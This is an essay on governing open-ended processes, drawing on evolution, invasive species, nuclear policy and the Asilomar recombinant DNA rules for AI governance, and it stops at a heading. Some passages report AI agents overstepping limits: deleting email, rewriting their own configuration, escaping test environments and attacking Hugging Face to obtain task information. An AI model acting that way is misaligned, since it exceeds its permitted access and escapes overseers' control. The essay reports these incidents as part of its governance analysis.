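# Institutional precedents for controlling open-ended processes, and what they suggest for AI

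## What makes a process open-ended, and why that makes it hard to control

An open-ended process keeps producing new results that its designers or overseers cannot list in advance. Examples include scientific research, biological evolution, financial markets and the operation of very complex machines. Governments, professions and industries have built many institutions to limit the harm from such processes, including halts on research, tests before a product reaches the public, inspectors stationed inside firms, liability rules and treaties. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) now propose many of the same institutions, usually citing a case where one seems to have worked. Whether the comparison holds depends on what made the original process hard to control and what the institution did about it.

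### Setting conditions instead of specifying products

The term "open-ended" comes from artificial life, a field that simulates evolution in computers. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) brought it into AI safety. In ordinary machine learning, an engineer specifies a target, such as accuracy in sorting images, and an algorithm adjusts a program towards it. In open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives and an environment and lets a population of candidates develop. In Tierra, an early system of this kind, the designer wrote one self-copying program and put it in a shared computer memory. Parasites evolved from it, and then parasites of those parasites.

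Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the designer's goal, the incentive the designer builds in, and what the resulting agents want. Their main example is evolution, treated as if its goal had been to produce intelligence. The built-in incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet it still produced humans. Human desires such as hunger and sex used to serve reproduction, but contraception now lets people have sex without reproducing. Mismatches can arise between the goal and the incentive, or between the incentive and what the agents want. The designer directly shapes only the incentive and the environment, and so is in roughly the same position as someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds.

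A formal definition followed from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. It is relative to an observer, who watches a system's outputs up to time $t$ and tries to predict the output at a later time $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the prediction error. The system is *novel* if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

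so that an observer who stops learning at $t$ will always meet something harder to predict further on. It is *learnable* if a longer history always helps:

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. Television static is not novel, because once the observer knows that the picture is random there is nothing more to find out. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary, unrelated channels is not learnable. Because an open-ended system keeps producing novelty, any list of possible harms drawn up today will eventually miss something. But an overseer who keeps watching the system will get better at predicting it, because it is learnable.

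### Foxes, toads and bees

How far can anyone steer such a process? Ecoffet and colleagues point to three biological cases, one encouraging and two not.

The encouraging example is an experiment in breeding tame silver foxes, which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that the breeders started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation they bred only the animals that responded to a human with friendly behaviour such as whining or tail-wagging, about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females. Thirty generations were enough to produce tame foxes, but *Human Social Evolution* notes that fur farmers had already kept the founding stock in captivity for about 50 years. It also reports that the tame foxes acquired floppy ears, curly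 tails, shorter snouts and a longer mating season, which the breeders had not selected for. Even this experiment therefore had unintended results, though they happened to be harmless.

The introduction of the cane toad went worse. Sugar growers had imported this large, poisonous toad to Puerto Rico to eat insect pests, and 150 were taken from there to Hawaii in 1932. According to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*, 101 of their descendants were taken to Australia in 1935, and thousands of the offspring were released along the Queensland coast. They made no difference to the pest problem. They now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres, and *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard that eats them, declined by more than 90 percent. The toads in Hawaii are relatively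 sedentary, so studying them there first would probably have taught a regulator little about what they would do in Australia. The toads also kept changing after release. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* describes shifts in body shape, physiology and behaviour across Australia, many of which persist in young raised in captivity.

The "killer bees" were at least kept behind a barrier at first. The Brazilian government wanted a bee that would make more honey in the tropics, and in 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought back 36 African queens. His team kept the hives behind queen excluders, which stop a queen from leaving. *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon* reports that in October 1957 a local beekeeper removed the excluders and 26 queens left with small swarms. Their hybrids with European bees spread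 across nearly the whole American continent in under 40 years, and *Massive envenomations by bees in French Guiana* cites more than 400 deaths in Venezuela over 15 years. An unplanned benefit is that the hybrids survive infestation by the Varroa mite, and *Natural selection, selective breeding, and the evolution of resistance of honeybees* reports that beekeepers where the hybrids live generally do not need to treat for it.

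The fox breeders chose which animals would reproduce in every generation, and they could see the trait they were selecting for. Nobody made that choice for the toads, or for the bees after October 1957. Three cases chosen as illustrations can't establish a rule, but they suggest looking at who controls the step from one generation of products to the next, and for how long.

Ecoffet and colleagues also recommend studying human systems of innovation, such as science, research funding and the responsible disclosure of software flaws. They caution that it is unclear how well lessons from such systems will carry over to computational search, a caveat that applies to every precedent for AI. One reason for doubt is that computational search can move much faster. Foxes breed about once a year, while a population of programs can go through many generations in a day, so an institution that meets quarterly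 would see only the result.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The toads also illustrate a problem of timing that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. His short version, quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. The technology has become entrenched because firms have invested in it, users have adjusted their habits, and makers of other products have come to depend on it, so each group has a reason to resist change.

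Collingridge proposed remedies for this dilemma, though readers often take it as a counsel of despair. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) revisits them. He wanted decision-makers to prefer *corrigible* technologies, meaning those in which people can find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply, and to keep alternatives alive so that no single technology becomes indispensable. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has at least the last two. However, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or alter it within hours, which nobody could do with a dam. That advantage disappears once the company publishes the model for anyone to download.

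Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that Collingridge's dilemma is real but less crippling than its starkest version implies. He asked separately whether people knew enough to choose a control and whether they had the power to impose it. People often know more than Collingridge assumed, because a new technology may cause harm through a familiar mechanism. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose effects chemists understand. Regulators acted only after millions of polluting cars were on the road, but they did catch up. Regulation was slow and bitterly contested when the mechanism of harm was itself new, as with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer.

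Parson put AI, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, in the group of technologies he considered hardest to control. Each is so loosely defined that its name covers many different activities, and a control based on that name will restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. This still seems true of AI as a whole, but less so of frontier model training, which takes place in a small number of firms. Parson found that concentration in a few technically competent organisations was one of the conditions behind successful control.

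### Normal accidents and the reply to them

Collingridge focused mostly on harms that accumulate as people use a technology, while the sociologist Charles Perrow focused on sudden failures. Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) followed the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and his theory concerns two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways the operators did not plan and cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. When a system has both properties, a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever steps people take to increase safety, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a page from a United States health agency. Safety devices can add to the problem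 because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

According to a university *Book Review*, Perrow's theory leaves out harms that a system does by design, such as those from the gases released by burning fossil fuels. The theory also would not cover an AI system that does damage while working exactly as its owner wishes.

The reply came from Todd La Porte's group at Berkeley, which studied organisations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 article by La Porte and Paula Consolini, frames the dispute as whether culture, design, training and shifts of authority can make up for complexity and tight coupling. This school recommends practices such as constant training, learning from near misses and rehearsing imagined failures. *High reliability organizations* (2019) leaves open whether such practices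 consistently reduce accidents or the ideal is "more chimera than reality".

The two sides were not always arguing about the same thing, which is part of the trouble. Carroll and his co-authors, in the journal *Organization Studies*, complain that both schools fail to distinguish reliability from safety. A valve that opens every time on command is reliable, but it is unsafe if a command at the wrong moment makes it release poison gas.

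Civil nuclear power is the natural test of the two schools' claims. Parson reports that Three Mile Island has a projected death toll of zero, and that Chernobyl killed about 35 people at the time and may kill some 4,000 more through cancer. He compares this with the estimated 13,200 people killed in the United States in 2010 alone by pollution from coal-fired power stations. He attributes nuclear power's safety record to redundant safety layers, a small number of plants and the near absence of political opposition to strict control. Perrow's followers can say that the accidents confirmed their prediction, while their opponents can say that the accidents killed far fewer people than anyone feared.

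### Regulatory capture

The firms that build a new technology have most of the knowledge about it, so an overseer has to learn largely from them. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Even without bribery, officials may rely on the industry's data, hire from its staff, and gradually come to share its view of which risks are realistic.

Collingridge, as Genus and Stirling explain, described several related mechanisms. Funding for expertise is unequal, so one side of a dispute has more experts than the other. Secrecy rules shield key facts from criticism. A single authority can also dominate a field. In the 1930s, the findings of Kehoe, a leading specialist on lead, became the basis for an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Parson adds that in fisheries the safe catch is uncertain, and political pressure tends to settle the uncertainty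 in favour of catching more. None of this proves that a given regulator is captured. Proving that would require decisions that favoured the firms against the evidence.

Open-endedness makes the exposure worse, because the regulator has to keep going back to the firm as the technology changes. If the technology stood still, the regulator could learn it once and then keep some distance. This complicates Parson's own proposal to give more authority to technically expert bodies that can tighten or loosen controls as they learn. He worries about these bodies' democratic accountability, but their dependence on the firms for expertise seems at least as serious.

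### In what sense current AI is open-ended

Strictly speaking, a trained model that nobody alters is not open-ended. Hughes and colleagues made this point in 2024 about the foundation models of the time, the large general models behind chatbots. Their training data was fixed, so an observer who had fully learned it would no longer be surprised by the models. Hughes and colleagues allowed for ways around this limit, since companies retrain models on new data and a model can combine ideas in new ways from the material it is given during use.

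*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, which it says are not yet widely deployed. Agents with memory, tools and the ability to revise their own instructions lie somewhere in between.

One sign of open-endedness is that a system keeps gaining capabilities after training. OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks with a user's own accounts and tools, reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while a community registry of add-on skills for it grew past 5,400. Whoever trained the underlying model could not have tested it with all of those skills. Agents also act in ways nobody specified. Sheth and colleagues relay reports of one agent that deleted email after losing an instruction to ask first, and of another that added instructions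 to its own configuration file, which changed its behaviour for two weeks before anyone noticed. These are second-hand accounts of single incidents, so they do not show how often such things happen.

AI is also used in research, including research on AI. In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues pointed to programs that searched for better neural network designs, and described search algorithms running whole AI research programmes of their own as an ambitious end point. The systems that Sheth and colleagues survey six years later write programs, propose scientific results and refine their own output with little human help. As this spreads, the products of the process help make the next ones, and the people who set the original incentives are one step further removed from the results.

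Sheth and colleagues draw a consequence for safety testing. Let $h(A)$ be the harm from an output $A$, and $M_t$ what the observer knows at time $t$. The estimated risk is $R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]$, and an output passes if this lies below a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time when an output at $t'$ passes but a later one at $t^*$ does not:

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

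This defines a kind of failure but doesn't measure how common it is. It still explains why a single approval before release, which may suit a product that stays the same, is a poor fit for a system that keeps changing.

### Three questions to ask of a precedent

*Did the harm stay low?* Counting can answer this for frequent harms, but for rare catastrophes a clean record is weak evidence that an institution works. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and that a good institution would cut this to 1 percent. The chance of thirty years without a disaster is $0.98^{30}$, about 55 percent, without the institution, and $0.99^{30}$, about 74 percent, with it. Thirty years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the institution works as if it doesn't. Parson makes the same point about nuclear power, without the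 arithmetic, and adds that a properly tracked record of smaller failures is better evidence than the absence of large ones.

Showing that an institution caused an outcome requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. The hardest example in Parson's survey concerns particle accelerators. Before new machines started up at Brookhaven on Long Island and at CERN near Geneva, a few experts thought that collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, while others called this impossible. Panels assessed the risk, the experiments went ahead, and no disaster followed. The assessments prevented nothing if the danger was never real, and if it was real, they may have been a formality before a gamble that succeeded by luck. The outcome looks the same in either case. Comparing places or periods that differ in whether they had the institution, and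 in little else, gives better evidence, but such comparisons are often unavailable.

An institution's success in one setting can depend on conditions that its admirers never mention. Fox breeding depended on control over every mating. Nuclear safety, on Parson's account, depended on having few plants, competent operators, and wide agreement that the danger justified strict rules. For AI, such conditions may hold at one stage of the technology but not at another. A regulator can find the few firms that train frontier models, but has no comparable way to find everyone who runs a downloaded copy.

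## How precedents are used in arguments about AI

People who argue about how to govern AI often compare it to something familiar and then borrow an institution from that area. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, draws on a 2023 catalogue by Matthijs Maas for comparisons with fire, climate change, the human brain and first contact with aliens. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, puts the number of such comparisons above fifty and thinks the one with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the rest.

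People have used the comparison between AI and nuclear technology to support very different proposals. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants. Gibbons adds that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to advanced AI. If the same comparison can support both an inspectorate and a race, it gives no basis for choosing between them.

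*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. For each, Vermeer asks what resources a competitor needs, whether the main users are public or private, how serious the security risks are and whether people agree on them, and whether there are physical assets that someone can control. He suggests that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that could do broad harm, costs a lot to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets, while the internet's model may suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is easy to get but may be very dangerous, he suggests looking to genetic engineering, and he advises caution about copying the governance of encryption.

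This is more useful than asking what AI as a whole resembles, but a single model can move from one of Vermeer's classes to another. A frontier model is near the nuclear case during training, which takes an enormous number of specialised chips. Once the developer publishes the model, it belongs with genetic engineering or encryption. Vermeer's scheme also requires someone to know how dangerous a system is before choosing an institution for it, and Collingridge thought people lack that knowledge early on.

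### Forty-three works on the nuclear precedent

Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, then followed up their references. She kept works whose main aim was to offer insight into AI risk or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined to include the wider Cold War. She then excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory or made no recommendations for AI, which left 43.

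These rules probably skew the review's sample towards people who found the comparison with nuclear history useful, because a critic who thinks that none of that history carries over has little to recommend based on it. Hatz still reports many objections, because the writers she included raise plenty themselves.

She sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, especially from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945. Secrecy is a contested subject in these works. Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret, had at best limited or ambiguous success. Ord points to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. He argues that if that project leaked, a leading AI team can't put off safety work until just before it builds something powerful,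 because rivals will be close behind and leave it little time.

Other works deal with strategy between rival states. Stafford and colleagues modeled a technology race that combines the fears behind an arms race with the advantage of finishing first in a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages a competitor to deploy a less mature system sooner.

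Another group of works covers international institutions and agreements, often using the IAEA as a model. Most of these writers also stress that parts of the model fit badly. The remaining works cover safety regulation within one country and compare AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines or finance. Hatz finds this newer group quite optimistic. That makes sense, since a national regulator can license and punish a firm without first getting a rival government to agree.

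### What does not carry over

In September 2026, two experts criticized the nuclear comparison in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, carried in Russian. Several of their objections also apply to other precedents.

One difference is that people can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, explains that people can copy, transfer and adapt a model. An inspector who counts containers of uranium can notice that one is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. Several writers in Hatz's review would therefore control the chips, which are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues, who make this case in detail, concede that chips are harder to detect than nuclear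 material because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

The two experts also point out that governments built and still control nuclear weapons, while private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI, and build it faster than governments can write rules. Nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses, whereas AI is spreading through almost every part of the economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the comparison conceptually flawed, mainly because of this breadth.

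People also disagree about the risk itself. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned fear of nuclear weapons into political action, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that their models got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, which alarmed officials in Washington. But the incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage, so the two experts doubt that events like these can sustain the political pressure needed for lasting oversight.

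These objections are stronger against some institutions than others. Copying is a severe problem for any scheme that works by counting objects. It matters much less to a rule that makes a company pay for harm or report its accidents, because the rule still binds the company after the file is copied. The role of private firms is an argument against modeling AI governance on an arms treaty between governments, but regulators of banks and aircraft makers have always dealt with private firms. Speed is a problem for nearly every institution, and disagreement about risk is a problem for any that needs a new law or treaty. On balance, the objections weigh more heavily on international schemes than on domestic ones. LaRoche and Panda (2026) similarly conclude in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent work and should come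 before international frameworks.

### Learning from the differences

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be valuable even when the two things differ greatly. She finds that writers use the nuclear case to supply a conceptual language, draw cautionary lessons and widen the range of options that people will discuss. She argues that none of these uses requires the close resemblance that transplanting a policy would.

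For conceptual language this seems right. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from September 2026, borrows two games from Cold War strategy. Suppose that two rivals can each race or slow down. Write $T$ for the payoff from racing while the other slows, $R$ for both slowing, $P$ for both racing and $S$ for slowing while the other races. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the ordering

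$$T>R>P>S,$$

so each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed. Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, has the ordering

$$T>R>S>P.$$

Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. In Chicken, a crash is worse than losing, so a driver who is certain the other won't swerve should swerve. Players who meet repeatedly in a Prisoner's Dilemma can settle into something stable, as he says the superpowers did through deterrence, but he sees nothing stable about AI.

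The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rank the outcomes in the same order, except that in Chicken both sides racing is worse than losing the race. President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", which Kluth quotes, fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who expects an unrestrained race to end in extinction is describing Chicken. The games help to identify where these views differ, and would do so even if AI models had nothing in common with warheads, but neither the games nor the history of the Cold War can show which view is right.

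Cautionary lessons depend more on a precedent's resemblance to AI than Hatz's reply suggests. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to Soviet suspicion that it would cement American dominance. They warn that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The warning is plausible, but it depends on a similarity between the two cases, namely that a government behind in AI today would react roughly as the Soviet Union did then.

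Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a successful nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. A difference between nuclear technology and AI supports such a lesson only if it removes a condition on which the policy depended. For example, radiation detectors at a border can find uranium but not chips, because chips aren't radioactive. That difference doesn't affect an official's ability to track chips through their makers' sales records.

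Gibbons compares the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of a few AI companies, who decide on their own whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him or her, and officers may refuse an illegal order, whereas a chief executive answers to investors and shareholders. Gibbons concludes from this difference that deployment decisions at AI companies need safeguards from outside.

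She does the same with what the US Department of Defense calls surety, keeping weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", which she considers much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. Armed forces guard warheads, while AI companies make money by distributing their product as widely and quickly as possible. Even testing is hard to secure. In July 2026, as she recounts in War on the Rocks, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Much of her own argument therefore depends on a nuclear analogy, although her article's subtitle describes such analogies as steering policy off course. She disagrees with Kluth less than the two titles suggest.

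Precedents can widen the options people consider. Hatz points out that Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, could seriously propose international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt. People who suggest an international monopoly over AI chips can therefore answer that leaders have considered such things before. That does not mean the idea would work, and several of the nuclear proposals failed. A vivid comparison can also narrow debate. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race.

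In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Coral considered nuclear weapons a counterproductive analogy for AI. She preferred the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded international effort to read the whole of human DNA, as an example of directing a revolutionary technology towards public benefit. That project was not open-ended, because its planners could say in advance what the finished product would be, and its main purpose was to produce and share knowledge. A government that wants more people to benefit from AI may learn from it, but it is much less useful to a government worried about agents that break out of a test.

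### Few cases, and famous ones

Even a well-chosen precedent is only one case. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe admit this limit in their own study. Forty-three works on nuclear history do little to overcome it, because they all cover the same history.

A little arithmetic shows how weak a short list of successes is. If an institution fails in a fraction $f$ of cases, the chance that it succeeds in all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves standing at the usual 95 percent level:

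$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an institution succeeded in every cited case, and the cases are independent, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its failure rate is 95 percent for one case, 63 percent for three, and 26 percent for ten. Someone who cites three successes and no failures therefore hasn't ruled out that the institution fails more often than it works.

Writers on AI mostly choose well-known precedents, such as the IAEA or Asilomar, the 1975 meeting at which biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, and they already know how these cases turned out. Suppose, with invented figures, that twenty technologies had a controlling institution and twenty had none, and that half of each group caused no serious harm, so the institutions made no difference. An author looking for success stories would still find ten technologies with an institution and no serious harm, enough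 for a persuasive book. The book would leave out the ten that did equally well without an institution, because there would be no institution to write about. Choosing famous failures, such as the Baruch Plan, biases the evidence in the opposite direction.

Counting the less famous cases too would correct this. The essay in *Foreign Affairs* begins such a count for nuclear weapons. It starts with the usual success story. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have the bomb within a decade, but nearly every state later joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine have the bomb now. Minval's text then goes through governments that had weapons programmes or ambitions, and what happened to each.

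| Outcome | Governments | Explanation in the essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave up under outside pressure | South Korea, Taiwan, Libya | Pressure from the United States, joined by Britain over Libya; South Korea and Taiwan also received security guarantees and market access |
| Lost the programme to an attack | Iraq, Syria | Israeli air strikes |
| Gave up for domestic reasons | Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa | Cost in the first two; democratic change in Argentina and Brazil; the end of apartheid and new priorities in South Africa, which had built six warheads |
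| Built the bomb | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Determined, and able to withstand pressure |

Ten of the fourteen ended up without nuclear weapons, so governments do sometimes abandon a technology they had strong reasons to want. But the essay does not give the treaty or its inspectors as the main reason for any of the ten. A reader who knew only Kennedy's forecast and today's total would probably credit the treaty and its inspectors with most of the difference.

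The list has its own biases. The two experts assembled it to make an argument, and some entries are oversimplified. Iraq, for example, continued its programme in secret after the Israeli raid of 1981 and lost it only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. A larger problem is that the list includes only governments that had started a programme or seriously considered one. If the treaty worked mainly by discouraging others from ever starting, the list would omit its successes. A better test would take every country with the industry to build a bomb and compare how many started a programme before and after joining the treaty, though countries that join may be the ones that had already lost interest.

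The 81 years without nuclear war also need careful interpretation, because near misses suggest that luck deserves part of the credit that many people give to arms control talks, hotlines and deterrence. The essay cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo and American fighters with nuclear weapons went to escort a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Parson recommends tracking smaller failures of this kind.

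## Pausing research and containing it: recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. The halt lasted about seven months, until biologists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed on precautions that would let most of the work go ahead. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a piece for American public radio, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could do the same and described a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists faced a milder form of the same problem.

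### From a letter to a rulebook

The people who raised the alarm were doing the research themselves. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, recounted the events in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Scientists at a conference in July 1973 voted to send an open letter to the National Academy of Sciences. The academy formed a committee, whose members published the call for a halt a year later. They also asked NIH to appoint advisers to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975. NIH set up its advisory committee that October, and about 150 people attended the meeting at Asilomar in February, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries.

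Under the committee's letter, the halt would end once scientists either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The Asilomar participants settled for the second. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that evaluating the hazards had "proved to be extremely difficult", and that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors. But people at the meeting now realised they could build bacteria that would hardly multiply outside a laboratory, which Berg and colleagues thought could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

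### Matching the barrier to the risk

In a typical recombinant DNA experiment, a scientist joins a piece of foreign DNA to a carrier called a vector (a virus or a small ring of bacterial DNA) and puts the result into a host bacterium, which copies it as it divides. The Asilomar rules set four levels of containment, using both physical barriers, such as air locks, and biological ones, meaning hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside the lab.

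| Level | Kind of experiment | Main physical precautions | Host and vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem no more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones arrive |
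| Moderate | A real chance of an agent that causes disease or upsets an ecosystem | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lowered air pressure | Appreciably impaired outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

A biologist in 1975 who wanted the human gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, would start by cloning random fragments of human DNA in bacteria. Because human DNA might contain hidden viruses that can infect people, she would need a moderate-risk laboratory and a host with limited ability to grow outside it. Once she had fully characterised a fragment and found nothing dangerous in it, she could copy it with ordinary vectors at the moderate level, or at the low level when safer vectors became available.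 If she had the purified gene, knew what it did and could judge it non-toxic, the low level would be enough even with ordinary vectors.

The insulin gene would have been more of a problem, because Berg and colleagues counted a substance as toxic if a microbe living in the body might upset the metabolism by producing it, and insulin seems to fit that description. They also deferred some experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, working with toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

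NIH's June 1976 guidelines replaced the Asilomar recommendations with stricter conditions, according to its *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. *Appendix I*, from a later edition, sets a numerical standard for the biological barrier when the host is a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the vector is a virus. No more than one virus particle in $10^8$ may perpetuate the foreign DNA under conditions that imitate the natural environment.

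The two kinds of barrier multiply. Suppose an experiment contains $N$ particles, a fraction $p$ gets past the physical barriers, and a fraction $q$ of those can perpetuate the foreign DNA outside. The expected number of escapes that matter is

$$E=Npq.$$

If a culture contains $N=10^{12}$ particles and a fraction $q=10^{-8}$ of them could carry the DNA onwards after escaping, then with no physical barrier 10,000 particles could do so. A laboratory that lets out one particle in a million reduces the expected number to 0.01. Both $N$ and the one-in-a-million rate are invented figures. A larger culture raises $N$, which is one reason to be wary of industrial volumes. The calculation also assumes that the physical and biological barriers fail independently, but a careless worker could defeat both by picking the wrong strain and leaving the cabinet open.

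NIH published the guidelines before completing the usual environmental review because it thought organisms were more likely to escape while there were no rules. Universities set up local biosafety committees, and the national advisory committee continued to review the rules. After a major revision in December 1978, NIH changed them about every three months. In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. NIH was still proposing changes twenty years after the first version, in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996).

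### A clean record and an uncertain danger

No known disaster followed, which is what one would expect whether the precautions worked or there was little to prevent. The same is true of the particle accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN. After years of experiments, Bernard Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* still described the risks as hypothetical. NIH had conceded in 1976 that its confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because it had so little data.

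The later relaxation of the rules is somewhat better evidence. NIH paid for experiments to measure the risks while it was loosening them, so it had some evidence to guide its decisions. But it also funded the work it regulated, which gave it a reason to read the results favourably. I think the case is good evidence that scientists can stop work, write graded rules and revise them within a few years, but weak evidence that such rules would contain a serious danger.

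### Why the biologists could agree

The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately confined it to safety. Berg and colleagues did not mention biological weapons or altering human heredity in their statement. A non-scientist who attended brought many of the leaders back to Asilomar twenty-five years later, and described the reunion in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). The consensus at the reunion was that the first meeting had succeeded only because of this restriction to safety.

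In the summer of 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated whether Harvard should build a recombinant DNA laboratory. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city referred the question to a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they let the research proceed with safeguards close to those from Asilomar. The article credits these clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. That is doubtful without a comparison, since Cambridge also had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the board shows that lay people can assess technical evidence and reach a usable verdict.

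Scientists also gave up little by complying. The halt covered only certain experiments and was due to end with a meeting. Berg and colleagues noted that nobody had yet found a practical application, so no company was losing sales.

Afterwards, federal agencies enforced the rules mainly through research funding. NIH's guidelines at first applied only to research that it funded, and other federal agencies then adopted them for their own funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A university laboratory that broke the rules could lose grants that would be hard to replace. Congress considered extending the rules to private industry but never did, although many companies voluntarily submitted their plans to NIH.

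### When containment fails

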